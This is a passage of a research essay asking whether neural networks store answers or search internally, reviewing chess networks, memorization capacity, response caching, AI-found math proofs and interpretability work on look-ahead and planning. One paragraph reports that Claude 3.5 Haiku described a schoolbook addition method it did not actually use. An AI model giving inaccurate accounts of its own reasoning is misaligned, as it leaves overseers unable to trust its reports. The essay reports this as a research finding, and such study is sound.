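| Ruoss and colleagues | – | 2299 | – |
| Leela Chess Zero (Chessformer) | 2374 | 2466 | – |

The first three rows come from a tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran, with 400 simulations per move in the last column. The version of Stockfish that had supplied the training data rated 2711 in the same tournament, 412 points above the network. With that gap, the network would be expected to take about 9 percent of the points in a match against Stockfish. Ruoss and colleagues say it is unclear whether a larger network would close the gap.

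The last row is from *Chessformer*, by Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), who fixed the 270-million-weight network's rating at 2299 to put their ratings on the same scale. They trained a transformer with 191 million weights to imitate a Leela engine that examined 600 positions per move. The transformer treats each square of the board as a separate token and adapts to the way the pieces move. Playing its top suggestion after a single evaluation, it rated 75 points higher than Ruoss and colleagues' program and used about a fiftieth of the computation. So by 2026 a network could match the 2024 result without comparing moves outside the network.

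Search still helps a great deal. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) tested a single network at different search budgets. Its rating rose from 1,658 with no search to 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move, although the last tenfold increase added only 137 points. The developers of a smaller model, ChessLFM, added search to it, which according to *CHSM8* raised its rating by about 310 points and made each move take 30 times as long. Two other models in the same comparison used only one forward pass per move and still rated 50 to 70 points higher than ChessLFM with search, so good training can add more strength than a modest search. The strongest engines use both good training and search. Monroe and colleagues' network also made the full Leela engine, with its search, more than 100 points stronger.

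Miłosz and colleagues show where a single pass falls short. They gave Monroe and colleagues' network positions with a forced checkmate and counted a success only if it kept the mate at every move:

| Moves to mate | Solved in full |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% |
| 3 | 92.6% |
| 4 | 77.2% |
| 5 | 58.0% |

Longer solutions give the network more chances to make a mistake, but it also seems to find the first move less often. After the right first move in a mate in five, it faces a mate in four, and it solves 77.2 percent of the mates in four it was tested on. If these positions are similar to the tested ones, it finds the first move of a mate in five only about 75 percent of the time, compared with 94 percent for a mate in three.

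Miłosz and colleagues trained the network further by having it play against itself without search, which raised its score on mates in four slightly, to about 81 percent, and its rating by up to 17 points. Training it only on puzzles improved its puzzle scores more but made it about 260 rating points weaker in games, so puzzle scores are a poor guide to how much of an engine's overall judgment a network has learned.

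### No search program attached

Researchers call these chess networks "searchless", but the word describes the program around the network and can be misleading even there. Ruoss and colleagues' program loops through all the legal moves to compare them, so *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) counts programs of this type as depth-one search. Monroe and colleagues' version that plays the network's top suggestion has no such loop around the network.

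The network itself could still carry out a short search within a single forward pass. One forward pass of Monroe and colleagues' network takes about 7.6 billion arithmetic operations. With about 30 legal moves for each side, looking ahead one move and one reply involves about 900 positions, which leaves more than eight million operations for each. That is enough for a simple evaluation, and a network can do many such calculations in parallel in the same layers. This arithmetic shows only that the network is big enough to contain such a search, and is not evidence that training produces one.

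*Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* deliberately trained a network to look ahead by having it predict the positions that would follow as well as the next move. The network played 653 Elo points better than one trained to predict only the move, and 542 points better than an agent that used a tree search with 100 simulations. All the systems compared were weak by the standards of the programs above, and predicting one likely future isn't the same as comparing several. But the network predicts what will happen next without a separate search program, so the absence of such a program is poor evidence about what a network computes internally.

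The playing results don't establish whether the networks search internally either. Ruoss and colleagues found that networks with 8 or 16 layers solved far more puzzles than networks with 2 or 4 layers and the same number of weights, and they point out that a deeper network could carry out more steps of a search. But it could equally apply a longer series of rules. The falling scores on longer mates also fit both explanations. The network might search a few moves ahead and then run out of layers, or it might recognize patterns, and the longer patterns might be harder to learn. The evidence of look-ahead that Miłosz and colleagues cite, in one of Leela's networks, came from studying the network's internal activity rather than its moves.

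## How much of a language model's behavior could be stored answers

Ruoss and colleagues' chess network was too small to store its own training data, so it could not be the simplest kind of lookup table. The same comparison is harder to make for a language model because file size is a poor measure of how much the network has stored. A weight that takes up 16 bits on disk may hold far less than 16 bits of information about the training text.

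### Bits per parameter

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured storage by training small transformers on strings of 64 tokens, with each token drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries log2(2048) = 11 bits, so a string carries 704. The strings have no patterns, so general knowledge doesn't help to predict them. If a trained model predicts them better than chance, its weights must contain information about them.

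The amount follows from the probabilities the model assigns. With a suitable code, a model that gives the correct token probability p can record that token in −log2(p) bits. Before training, that is about 11 bits. If training raises the probability to one half, one bit is enough, so the weights supply the other ten. For N strings, the total is

```
bits stored  =  704 × N  −  (bits needed to record all N strings
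                             with the model's help)
```

When there were few strings, the models learned all of them. With more strings, the total amount they memorized rose, then leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter (parameters are the weights and the few other numbers that training adjusts). A model with 6.86 million parameters leveled off at 25.1 million bits, enough for about 36,000 strings. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

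Facts may be closer than random strings to what people mean by stored answers. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented people with random birth dates, cities, universities, majors and employers, and trained models on their biographies. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. One person's details come to about 48 bits, plus roughly 14 for the name, so at the higher rate a million parameters can hold about 33,000 people. The models can answer a question about someone's birthday however the biography worded it. They don't store these facts as sentences, so one stored fact serves many inputs.

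In a third experiment, *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) trained a two-layer transformer on an actual lookup table, which assigned each pair of numbers from 1 to 512 a random third number as its answer. The transformer learned 80 percent of the entries and stored 2.9 bits per parameter.

Two papers from 2026 leave a wide range of estimates for how many bits a model can store per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) takes 2 to 4 bits as the established range and uses it to estimate a model's parameter count from the facts the model recalls. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the method of Morris and colleagues with random labels and found only 0.78 to 0.83 bits. This doesn't refute the 3.6 bits that Morris and colleagues found, because the task and the networks were different, but it is a reason not to assume that 3.6 holds for every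 model and task.

To set these figures against the training text, take the 15 trillion tokens that Morris and colleagues give for a recent model with 8 billion parameters. An English token averages about four characters, and at one bit per character, the rate Shieber used for speech, the text comes to about 60 trillion bits after good compression. A model with a trillion parameters would then have room for the following:

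| Measured on | Bits per parameter | Total for 10^12 parameters | Share of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings (Morris and colleagues) | 3.6 | 450 GB | 6% |
| Random table (*Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*) | 2.9 | 360 GB | 5% |
| Facts, 1,000 exposures (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 2 | 250 GB | 3% |
| Facts, 100 exposures (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 1 | 125 GB | 2% |
| Random labels (*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*) | about 0.8 | 100 GB | 1% |

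Ruling out a lookup table by its size requires an upper limit on storage, but these figures are only the amounts that networks reached in training, and a better training method might reach more. The random-string networks also had at most 20 million parameters, so applying their result to a trillion parameters extrapolates it by a factor of 50,000. Still, even if all 16 bits of every parameter held text, a trillion-parameter model could hold only about 27 percent of its training text, so it can't contain a complete copy.

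### What would still fit

A language model could still store many answers. A 200-token reply takes about 800 bits, so a network with a capacity of 3.6 trillion bits could hold 4.5 billion replies if it stored nothing else.

How much a model stores also depends on its training data. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed their biographies with useless text, using seven useless tokens for every useful one. For facts that appeared 100 times, the network's capacity fell by a factor of 20. Marking the useful passages with a special token reduced the loss to a factor of two. A model is therefore much more likely to store the capital of France than an answer that appears on one obscure web page.

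Morris and colleagues also trained models on real web text after carefully removing duplicates. The models memorized individual passages until they reached their capacity. When trained on more text than that, they stored less about particular passages and became better at predicting new ones. The researchers then tested whether the models could reproduce the rest of a passage exactly from its first 32 tokens. Models trained on very little text completed every training passage. As the training set grew, the success rate on training passages fell until it nearly matched the rate on passages the models had never seen.

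A word-for-word reproduction of a training passage is weak evidence that the model stored it, since the model may complete passages it never saw in training just as often. Familiar-sounding output is therefore a poor reason to infer a lookup table. Completing new passages doesn't show that the model was searching either, because a good rule for continuing English would produce the same result.

### Tables made of text

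Another way to test the table hypothesis is to build the table and see how well it performs. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) did this with 5 trillion tokens of text. Its program finds the longest run of tokens at the end of a prompt that also occurs in the stored text, then predicts whatever came next there.

Older programs of this kind counted every phrase up to a fixed length, usually five tokens, and kept the counts in a table. A five-token table for 1.4 trillion tokens of text would take 28 terabytes, and longer phrases would need far more. Infini-gram keeps the text itself, along with a list of every position in it, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in the list, so the program can find them by repeatedly halving the part it has to search. The text and list together take 7 bytes per token, and each prediction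 takes a fraction of a second.

Liu and colleagues tested the program's accuracy using 360 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text, after removing documents that overlapped with the test passages. They counted a prediction as correct if the program gave the real next token a probability above one half. The program was correct for 47 percent of tokens, compared with 29 percent for a version limited to five-token phrases. It was correct more than 75 percent of the time when it could match at least 15 tokens of the prompt, but the typical match was about six tokens long.

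The program is good at completing words and names that have already begun, such as "hippopotamus" or, after "educated at Tr", the rest of "Trinity College". It is bad at predicting the first token of a name, which depends on a fact such as where someone studied. When Liu and colleagues combined its predictions with a neural model's, prediction of human text improved, but in open-ended writing the table sometimes proposed completely irrelevant tokens and the text went off course. The accuracy test doesn't reveal this weakness because the program predicts each token from human text, so one mistake doesn't lead to the next.

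GPT-J, a network with 6.7 billion parameters, was trained on the Pile. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 3 gigabytes, less than 2 percent of the compressed size of the Pile's 360 billion tokens. Adding the table improved GPT-J's predictions, closing about 10 percent of the gap to perfect prediction, so the network evidently hadn't stored everything in the table. Yet Liu and colleagues acknowledge that neural models have largely overtaken tables of this kind. Since the tables have all the text available, the networks can't be better because they remember more of it.

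This counts against one simple table. A program that matched prompts by meaning instead of exact wording would do better, and a network's stored phrases might be flexible in the same way. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) tested a more flexible set of rules. Each rule looks at up to seven preceding tokens, and for each token it requires an exact match, ignores the token, or allows any token in that place. It then predicts the next token from what followed the matching passages in the training text. After "the tired dog", for example, one rule looks up those exact words, and another looks up "the" and "dog" with any word between them.

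There are 378 such rules. On simple children's stories, the best-fitting rule's top prediction matched that of a 160-million-parameter transformer 78 percent of the time. On Wikipedia, with a larger model, the figure was 68 percent.

These numbers support the table hypothesis less strongly than they appear to, because Nguyen chose the rule separately for each token, after seeing the transformer's prediction. With 378 rules to choose from, some will agree by luck. A single rule fixed in advance, which used the longest match of up to seven tokens, agreed only 56.7 percent of the time. Nguyen acknowledges this and calls the rules descriptions of the predictions, not explanations. Something would still have to choose the right rule for each context, and that choice could take most of the computation. Nguyen also thinks current models plainly go beyond rules of this kind, for instance when someone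 asks for a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics.

### How often a stored reply would do

Block's machine stored whole replies rather than single tokens. Companies that run language models also have a reason to store whole replies, because reusing one is much cheaper than generating a new one. *Rethinking Caching for LLM Serving Systems* (2025) describes two methods. An exact-match cache reuses a reply only when someone sends an identical request. A semantic cache turns each request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, finds the closest earlier request, and reuses its reply if the two requests are similar enough.

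Exact repeats can be rare. *SemanticALLI* (2026) ran 500 specialized prompts through a cache and found no exact repeats, but about 39 percent were similar enough to an earlier prompt to reuse its reply. *Towards AI Search Paradigm* (2025) cites about 31 percent for users' queries in general. The rate depends heavily on the subject. *Category-Aware Semantic Caching for Heterogeneous LLM Workloads* (2025) gives 55 percent for requests to write code, 12 percent for ordinary chat and 6 percent for medical questions. The average across its categories, weighted by traffic, is about 34 percent.

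Three figures near one third are suggestive, but similar requests can need different answers. "What is 17 times 24?" and "What is 17 times 25?" are nearly identical, yet the reply to one is wrong for the other. *TweakLLM* (2025) tested a standard caching program on pairs of questions and judged that an error rate of 3 percent, even under ideal conditions, was too high for real products. It proposes having a small language model adapt the stored reply to the new request. This system isn't a table in Block's sense, because many requests share an entry and the program calculates the rest of each reply.

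As with the help desk, the rates fall quickly over several turns. If the turns were independent, a cache that could answer a third of the messages at each turn could answer every message in only about 0.4 percent of five-turn conversations.

The caching studies stored replies to only a limited number of earlier requests. A network with room for billions of answers, trained on much of the public internet, could cover more, so these studies can't set an upper limit on how many everyday requests a model might answer from storage. They do show that a modest store can answer a good part of some kinds of requests, so a model's success on common coding questions is poor evidence that it does more than retrieve answers.

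### Proofs that nobody had written

A better test uses questions whose answers weren't in the training text because nobody had found them. Until recently there were few good examples. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI reached the level of the best high school students at the International Mathematical Olympiad in mid-2025 and was solving famous open problems by late 2026, and that within a few months AIs or people relying heavily on them had solved dozens of open problems. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of the company's internal Claude models.

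The largest batch came on October 6, when OpenAI published results on 372 open problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the results to an internal model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. Only 78 of the results are counterexamples, which a program can sometimes find by trying one case after another. Most of the results prove or disprove a general statement by argument.

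One of the proofs concerns the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis places all the zeros in question on a single line, where the real part is 1/2. Before October, mathematicians knew that the real parts of these zeros lay between 0 and 1 but couldn't exclude zeros from a strip of any fixed width within that range. The model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. The proof is 199 pages long, and the proof-checking software Lean has verified it.

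This wasn't a stored answer, because there was no existing proof to copy. Storage space wasn't the obstacle, since at 3,000 characters per page the proof would take up about 600,000 bits, less than a millionth of what a trillion parameters might hold. An earlier proof about the zeros of the zeta function would not have gone unnoticed in an old journal, though solutions to minor problems sometimes do. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 problems on a list of questions posed by Paul Erdős changed from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, and that some of them had been solved years earlier.

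The pieces of a new proof can still come from storage. The mathematician Roman Sauer's favorite trick replaces a geometric space with an object from a different branch of mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he describes finding that trick, and two papers that used it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". The zeta proof draws on known methods too. Leech and colleagues write that it introduces a new sieve, a tool for counting primes, and that its stated contribution is making two existing methods compatible.

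Mathematicians disagree about how original the results are, and Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, refers to "clever new ideas" in all 372 papers. This disagreement matters little for the table hypothesis. Suppose the model had stored a thousand techniques and a proof needed five of them in the right order. There would be 10^15 possible sequences, and the training text wouldn't show which one works. The results rule out copying a finished answer, but the model could still have copied the individual techniques.

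Proofs are useful for this test only while they are new. Once a proof is public, later models may have read it.

### The whole system and the single pass

If the answers weren't stored, they had to be found at some point, and most of that work seems to have happened after the model received the problem. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that a typical result took 1 to 20 million tokens, and so about as many forward passes. A 30-page paper contains perhaps 30,000 tokens, so even at the low end the model wrote about thirty times as much as it would have needed to write out a stored proof.

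OpenAI released summaries of the model's attempts for ten of the proofs. Trying several approaches and keeping the one that works is a search. The summaries are compressed, and the other 362 results have no summaries. For those results, the evidence of search is the amount of text and the lack of any known rule that would lead directly to the proofs.

The search doesn't always need a large organization around the model. *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents spent 88 hours on one famous problem. But *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The zeta proof was an exception to the standard procedure. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* (thezvi) reports that after OpenAI's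 model Astra solved ten open problems in the summer, two other models proved one of the same results in an ordinary chat window.

Single-prompt results are also clearer evidence, because a human collaborator may do some of the searching. Epoch AI, which keeps a list of open problems for testing models, counts a problem as solved by AI only if the core ideas clearly came from the AI. It did not count a solution whose authors said they couldn't separate their own reasoning from the model's. The same question applies to the work on the Riemann hypothesis, where Alpöge worked with the models.

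None of this shows that a single forward pass searches. Following Levesque's pamphlet for adding long lists of numbers amounts to addition, even though the individual steps are lookups. Similarly, each pass of a language model might retrieve a familiar next step, or apply a rule for choosing one, while the model compares approaches only in its chain of thought.

Equally, each pass might compare several continuations internally before producing its token. The written record would look the same in both cases, because it contains only the chosen tokens and not any alternatives the pass may have compared.

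## What inspection of trained networks has found

If a forward pass compares options and rejects some, the rejected options may still leave traces in the network's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces. Anyone who has the weights can record these numbers, change some of them partway through a run, and let the run continue.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a particular fact from a network's activations, such as the move a player will make two turns later. A successful probe shows only that the activations contain this information, which the network may never use. Ablation sets some activations to zero, patching replaces them with activations from a run on a different input, and steering pushes them in a chosen direction. These three methods are stronger tests because they change the information and show whether the output changes too.

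### A table that became a rule

Modular addition is addition on a clock face. With 113 hours on the clock, 100 + 20 = 7. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on this task. They gave it the answers for about 3,800 (30 percent) of the 113² = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

The network's size doesn't rule out a lookup table. Each answer takes about 6.8 bits, so the complete table would take about 87,000 bits. The network has roughly 225,000 weights, and even at 0.8 bits per weight, the lowest of the measured storage rates, it could hold the table twice.

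At first the network did memorize. It soon answered every training pair correctly while doing badly on the rest. Only after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data, did its accuracy on the other pairs rise to nearly 100 percent. Researchers call this kind of late jump grokking. By then the network was calculating sums with trigonometry:

1. It places each number on a circle by computing cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113. It does this for five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
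2. It combines the two numbers with the identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and a similar one for the sine.
3. It gives every possible answer c a score, which is roughly the sum of cos(w(a + b − c)) over the five values of w.

For the right answer, a + b − c is a multiple of 113, so every cosine equals 1 and the five cosines, weighted equally, add up to 5. For an answer that is off by one, they add up to about −2.

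Step 3 seems better described as a direct rule than as search, even though the network scores 113 candidates and picks the best one. Almost any network that chooses from a list ends this way, including one that tells cats from dogs. By this step, the network has already computed where a + b lies on each circle, and the scores only measure how close each candidate is to that point.

Nanda and colleagues tested the explanation by removing parts of the calculation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output greatly increased the network's error, while removing everything except those frequencies cut the error by 70 percent. The last part of the network uses ten directions in the activations, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. When they removed those directions, the network did worse than uniform guessing.

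The same test shows when the network changed from table to rule. For the first 1,400 epochs, the network got its training pairs right without using the five frequencies. From then until about epoch 9,400, removing them did more and more harm, so the network was gradually coming to rely on the rule. Its ordinary error stayed flat for those roughly 8,000 epochs, on both training pairs and new ones, so its answers did not reveal the change. Accuracy jumped only when the network dropped its memorized answers, between epochs 9,400 and 14,000.

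A penalty on large weights drove the networks to replace the table with a rule, and they never did so without this or some similar pressure. So pressure toward simpler networks can turn a table into a rule without ever producing search. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric identities in a very different network, an image generator that does these sums with pictures.

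### Small tables inside a larger calculation

Language models trained on ordinary text seem to add differently. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million "features", many of which respond to a recognizable concept, and traced how these features affect one another on a single prompt. They then checked their findings by editing the original model. They estimate that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

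Given 36 + 59, the model uses two paths at once. One path estimates that the sum is near 92. The other uses what Lindsey and colleagues call a lookup-table feature, which responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and indicates that the answer ends in 5. Together they give 95, the number nearest 92 that ends in 5.

The model adds using a rule that includes a small table. One entry in the table is a feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, which is true of 200 of the 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. The feature is also active outside arithmetic problems, such as when the model predicts the year of a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal began was 1959, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the model predicted 1998.

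When asked how it got 95, the model wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The researchers found no sign that it had used this schoolbook method. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) cites a similar result by Nikankin and others, who found that networks can do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics instead of one general algorithm.

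Retrieval can also happen in stages. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku first activates features for Texas and then features for Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues swapped the Texas features for California ones, the model answered Sacramento. The model doesn't need a stored answer for every city, but this calculation doesn't involve comparing candidate answers.

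### Look-ahead in a chess network

Chess networks are a better place to look for search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a network from the Leela engine with 15 layers and 109 million weights. They ran it without the engine's search program and selected about 22,500 puzzles that it solves and a weaker network doesn't. In each puzzle the player moves, the opponent replies, and the player moves again, which the paper counts as the third move.

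The network keeps separate activations for each square of the board, so the researchers could test where it stores information about the third move. They altered each position slightly, for instance by removing a piece, and ran the network on the altered position. They then copied the activations for one square from this run into a run on the original position. Doing this in a middle layer for the square where the third move would land reduced the odds of the correct first move by enough to lower a 50 percent probability to 13 percent. The most influential of the other squares, excluding the first move's target and the altered square, would have lowered it to about 37 percent.

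The researchers also found a component that carries information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Blocking that connection, which is one number among about 1.5 million of its kind, reduced the network's probability for the correct first move. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, the drop was large enough to take a probability of 50 percent to 18 percent or less. Other components link squares that a knight, bishop or rook could move between, and appear to compute what a piece could do after the third move. A probe trained on the network identified the third move 92 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for one trained on a copy of the network with random weights.

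This is good evidence that the network represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one. Following one line of play doesn't meet the definition of search, because it involves no comparison. Jenner and colleagues say they didn't test whether the network compares several lines, which they describe as "what one might call *search*".

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tested whether a network considers alternative lines, using 609 puzzles with two first moves that the network rated about equally. Disrupting the network's representation of the square of the third move in one line often made it more likely to choose the other line. So the network seems to represent both continuations and let each affect the choice. But the probabilities must add up to one, so lowering the probability of one move raises that of the other. Two pattern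 detectors, each raising the score of a different move, could produce the same result without predicting where either move leads. Cruz also found weak traces of moves up to the seventh, and acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

Even when a network does look ahead, the result may not decide its move. Sandmann and colleagues converted the activations at each layer of the same network into a choice of move, to see what it would have played had it stopped there. In 8,648 puzzles, an earlier layer ranked the winning move first, but the final output was a different move. Many of these positions were forced checkmates. The look-ahead was working as usual, but the last layers favored safer moves, often in place of a sacrifice. Steering the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats recovered 71.7 percent of the lost solutions.

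A system that searches must choose by its scores. In these positions the network found the right line, but a general preference for safety overrode it, so someone who had identified only the look-ahead would have predicted the wrong move.

### Plans in a box-pushing puzzle

The best evidence for search inside a network comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked targets. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the level unsolvable. Several groups have studied a type of network called DRC, which runs three layers three times before each move and carries its activations over to the next move. It learns from rewards alone, with no built-in planning algorithm or model of the game.

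Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, say that a planning agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. They trained probes to read, for each square, the direction in which a box would next leave it. Together, the probe outputs formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew from both ends, and some changed when they reached a wall. Making the agent stand still for five steps gave it 15 extra rounds of computation, and the routes became more accurate.

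They then tried to change the agent's mind, so to speak, in 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and 200 with a short and a long route for a box. They edited the activations to mark the short route as one it wouldn't use and to point toward the start of the long one. The agent had to work out the rest. These are the percentages of levels that it solved by the long route, compared with edits of similar strength that used random directions:

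| Layer edited | Agent's route | Random edit | Box's route | Random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The edits show that the agent acts on its plans. The evidence that it evaluates them is weaker, and consists mostly of examples in which a better route replaced a bad one. A network could revise a single plan this way without ever comparing two.

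Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) examined whether a DRC network searches in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. They defined search as generating several full or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the best. The network had a plan that predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead, and it sometimes walked in circles, which gave it time to improve the plan before doing anything irreversible. But they couldn't find a value attached to each plan, or two plans present at the same time, so they concluded with low confidence that the network didn't search.

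A year later, several of the same researchers examined that network's weights and came to a different conclusion. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that the plan can be read without a probe. The network has 96 channels, each a grid of activations laid over the board, and 59 of them hold pieces of the plan. A strong activation at a square in a "right" channel means that the agent or a box will move right from there. Erasing what the 59 channels carried over from earlier steps reduced the rate of solved levels by 57.6 percent, while doing the same to the other 37 reduced it by 10.5 percent.

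The weights between these channels build the routes:

1. The network marks first steps beside boxes and targets.
2. One set of weights extends each route forward from the boxes, and another extends it backward from the targets.
3. A wall adds a negative value, which travels back along the route and erases its last few steps, so that another route can take over.
4. Where two routes leave a square in different directions, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains.

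In one level, a box could reach its target equally well by going down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes were active at first, and within about two steps one had suppressed the other. When the researchers cut the connections between the two directions, both stayed active. The 2024 study had looked for this kind of simultaneous comparison between routes but not found it. The researchers also used what they had learned to get the network, which had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, to solve a 40-by-40 level by making its route-extending weights 1.4 times stronger.

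Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimizer. It seems to meet the definition of search, since it generates competing routes, tests them against walls and targets, and keeps one. It never calculates how long each route is. Shorter routes have an advantage because they connect first. That doesn't rule out search, because breadth-first search, a standard search algorithm, also finds the shortest path by reaching the goal that way first. It is less clear whether the network also represents its objective explicitly, as Hubinger and colleagues require. The activations behave somewhat like a score for each step, but they don't match the reward the network was trained on.

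### Networks trained to find paths

Researchers can also try to train a network to search. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) trained small transformers to take a list of one-way connections between points, a start and a goal, and output the next point on a path to the goal. Examples generated at random mostly had very short paths, and a model trained on them did badly on longer ones. A six-layer model trained on examples that made shortcuts useless became nearly perfect on graphs with up to 41 points.

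For every point, the trained model stores the set of points reachable from it. If point 3 is in the set for point 1, and point 5 is in the set for point 3, the next layer adds 5 to the set for point 1. Merging sets this way lets the distance covered grow exponentially with the number of layers. At the end, the model has to pick a neighbor of the start from which the goal is reachable. This step compares candidates, much as Shannon's Nim machine does. The earlier steps are closer to a direct rule, because the model works out what every point can reach, whether or not that point lies on a possible route.

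With this method, a model trained on problems up to 12 steps deep could solve problems of 13 and 14 steps but no deeper ones. The task was harder to learn on larger graphs, and adding weights didn't help. Letting the model write out intermediate steps made the task easier, but it still struggled on larger graphs.

In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can tell whether two points are connected in graphs up to 3^L steps across. The model learns the exact method from training graphs within that limit, but graphs beyond it teach a crude rule based on how many connections each point has. A three-layer model, whose limit is 27 steps, may therefore do better if its training leaves out wider graphs. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) found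 that larger models learned connectivity in grids more easily, but that graphs made of many separate chains remained difficult.

The 2024 paper predicted that transformers wouldn't learn to search robustly through standard training, however large they became. That prediction has little bearing on the system that produced OpenAI's proofs in October 2026, which could write millions of tokens per problem. The small models show that a transformer can fail to learn a method that it could carry out in a single forward pass.

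### Rhymes chosen in advance

For language models, most of the evidence about planning within a forward pass comes from poetry. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature there, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. In 25 other poems, they added features for a new word at the line break, and the model ended its line with that word 70 percent of the time. They found such planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

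The model had at least two candidates here, and it used the second when the researchers suppressed the first. That is closer to search than planning a single word would be. But the experiment doesn't show that the model chose between the words by judging how good a line each would give. The sound of "grab it" may simply activate several rhymes, and the model then uses the most strongly activated one.

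Three papers from 2026 looked for the same behavior in models with public weights, and they don't entirely agree. *What's the plan?* (2026) counts planning as successful only if a representation of the coming rhyme affects the last word and also makes the words in between lead up to it. It reports evidence of such planning across 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) steered the features for the rhyme and checked whether the middle of the line changed. It changed more than random variation would explain in models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, but not in models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion.

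Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, are more skeptical. They tested models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families at more than ten sizes. In all three families, a simple probe could decode the coming rhyme from activations at the line break, and worked better in larger models. But when they patched those activations, only Gemma-3-27B changed its rhyme. In the other models, the rhyme still depended on the last word of the first line, and the information at the line break had almost no effect. In Gemma-3-27B, the main influence on the rhyme shifts from that word to the line break around layer 30. Five attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, account for about 90 percent of this shift.

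Different methods may explain part of the disagreement. Steering can push a model with a stronger signal than it would ever produce by itself, so it may reveal a way of producing the output that the model could use but normally doesn't. Patching uses activations that the model produces on some other input. Ma and Rui's result seems more informative about what models do when left alone. Gemma-3-27B does choose its rhyme ahead of time, but a chosen rhyme is a goal for the line, and none of these experiments shows a model comparing alternative lines.

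### When several explanations fit

These studies all assume that a network's activations can reveal which algorithm it uses. Two papers from 2025 question this. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues trained networks on simple logical functions such as XOR, keeping the networks small enough to check possible explanations exhaustively. They found that different parts of one network could each account for its behavior, and that incompatible algorithms could each fit its activations.

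XOR shows how this can happen. A network could compute it as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a". The two formulas always give the same answer but have different intermediate steps. A network with more neurons than it needs may contain values that match the steps of both formulas, in which case a researcher who looks for only one formula will find it.

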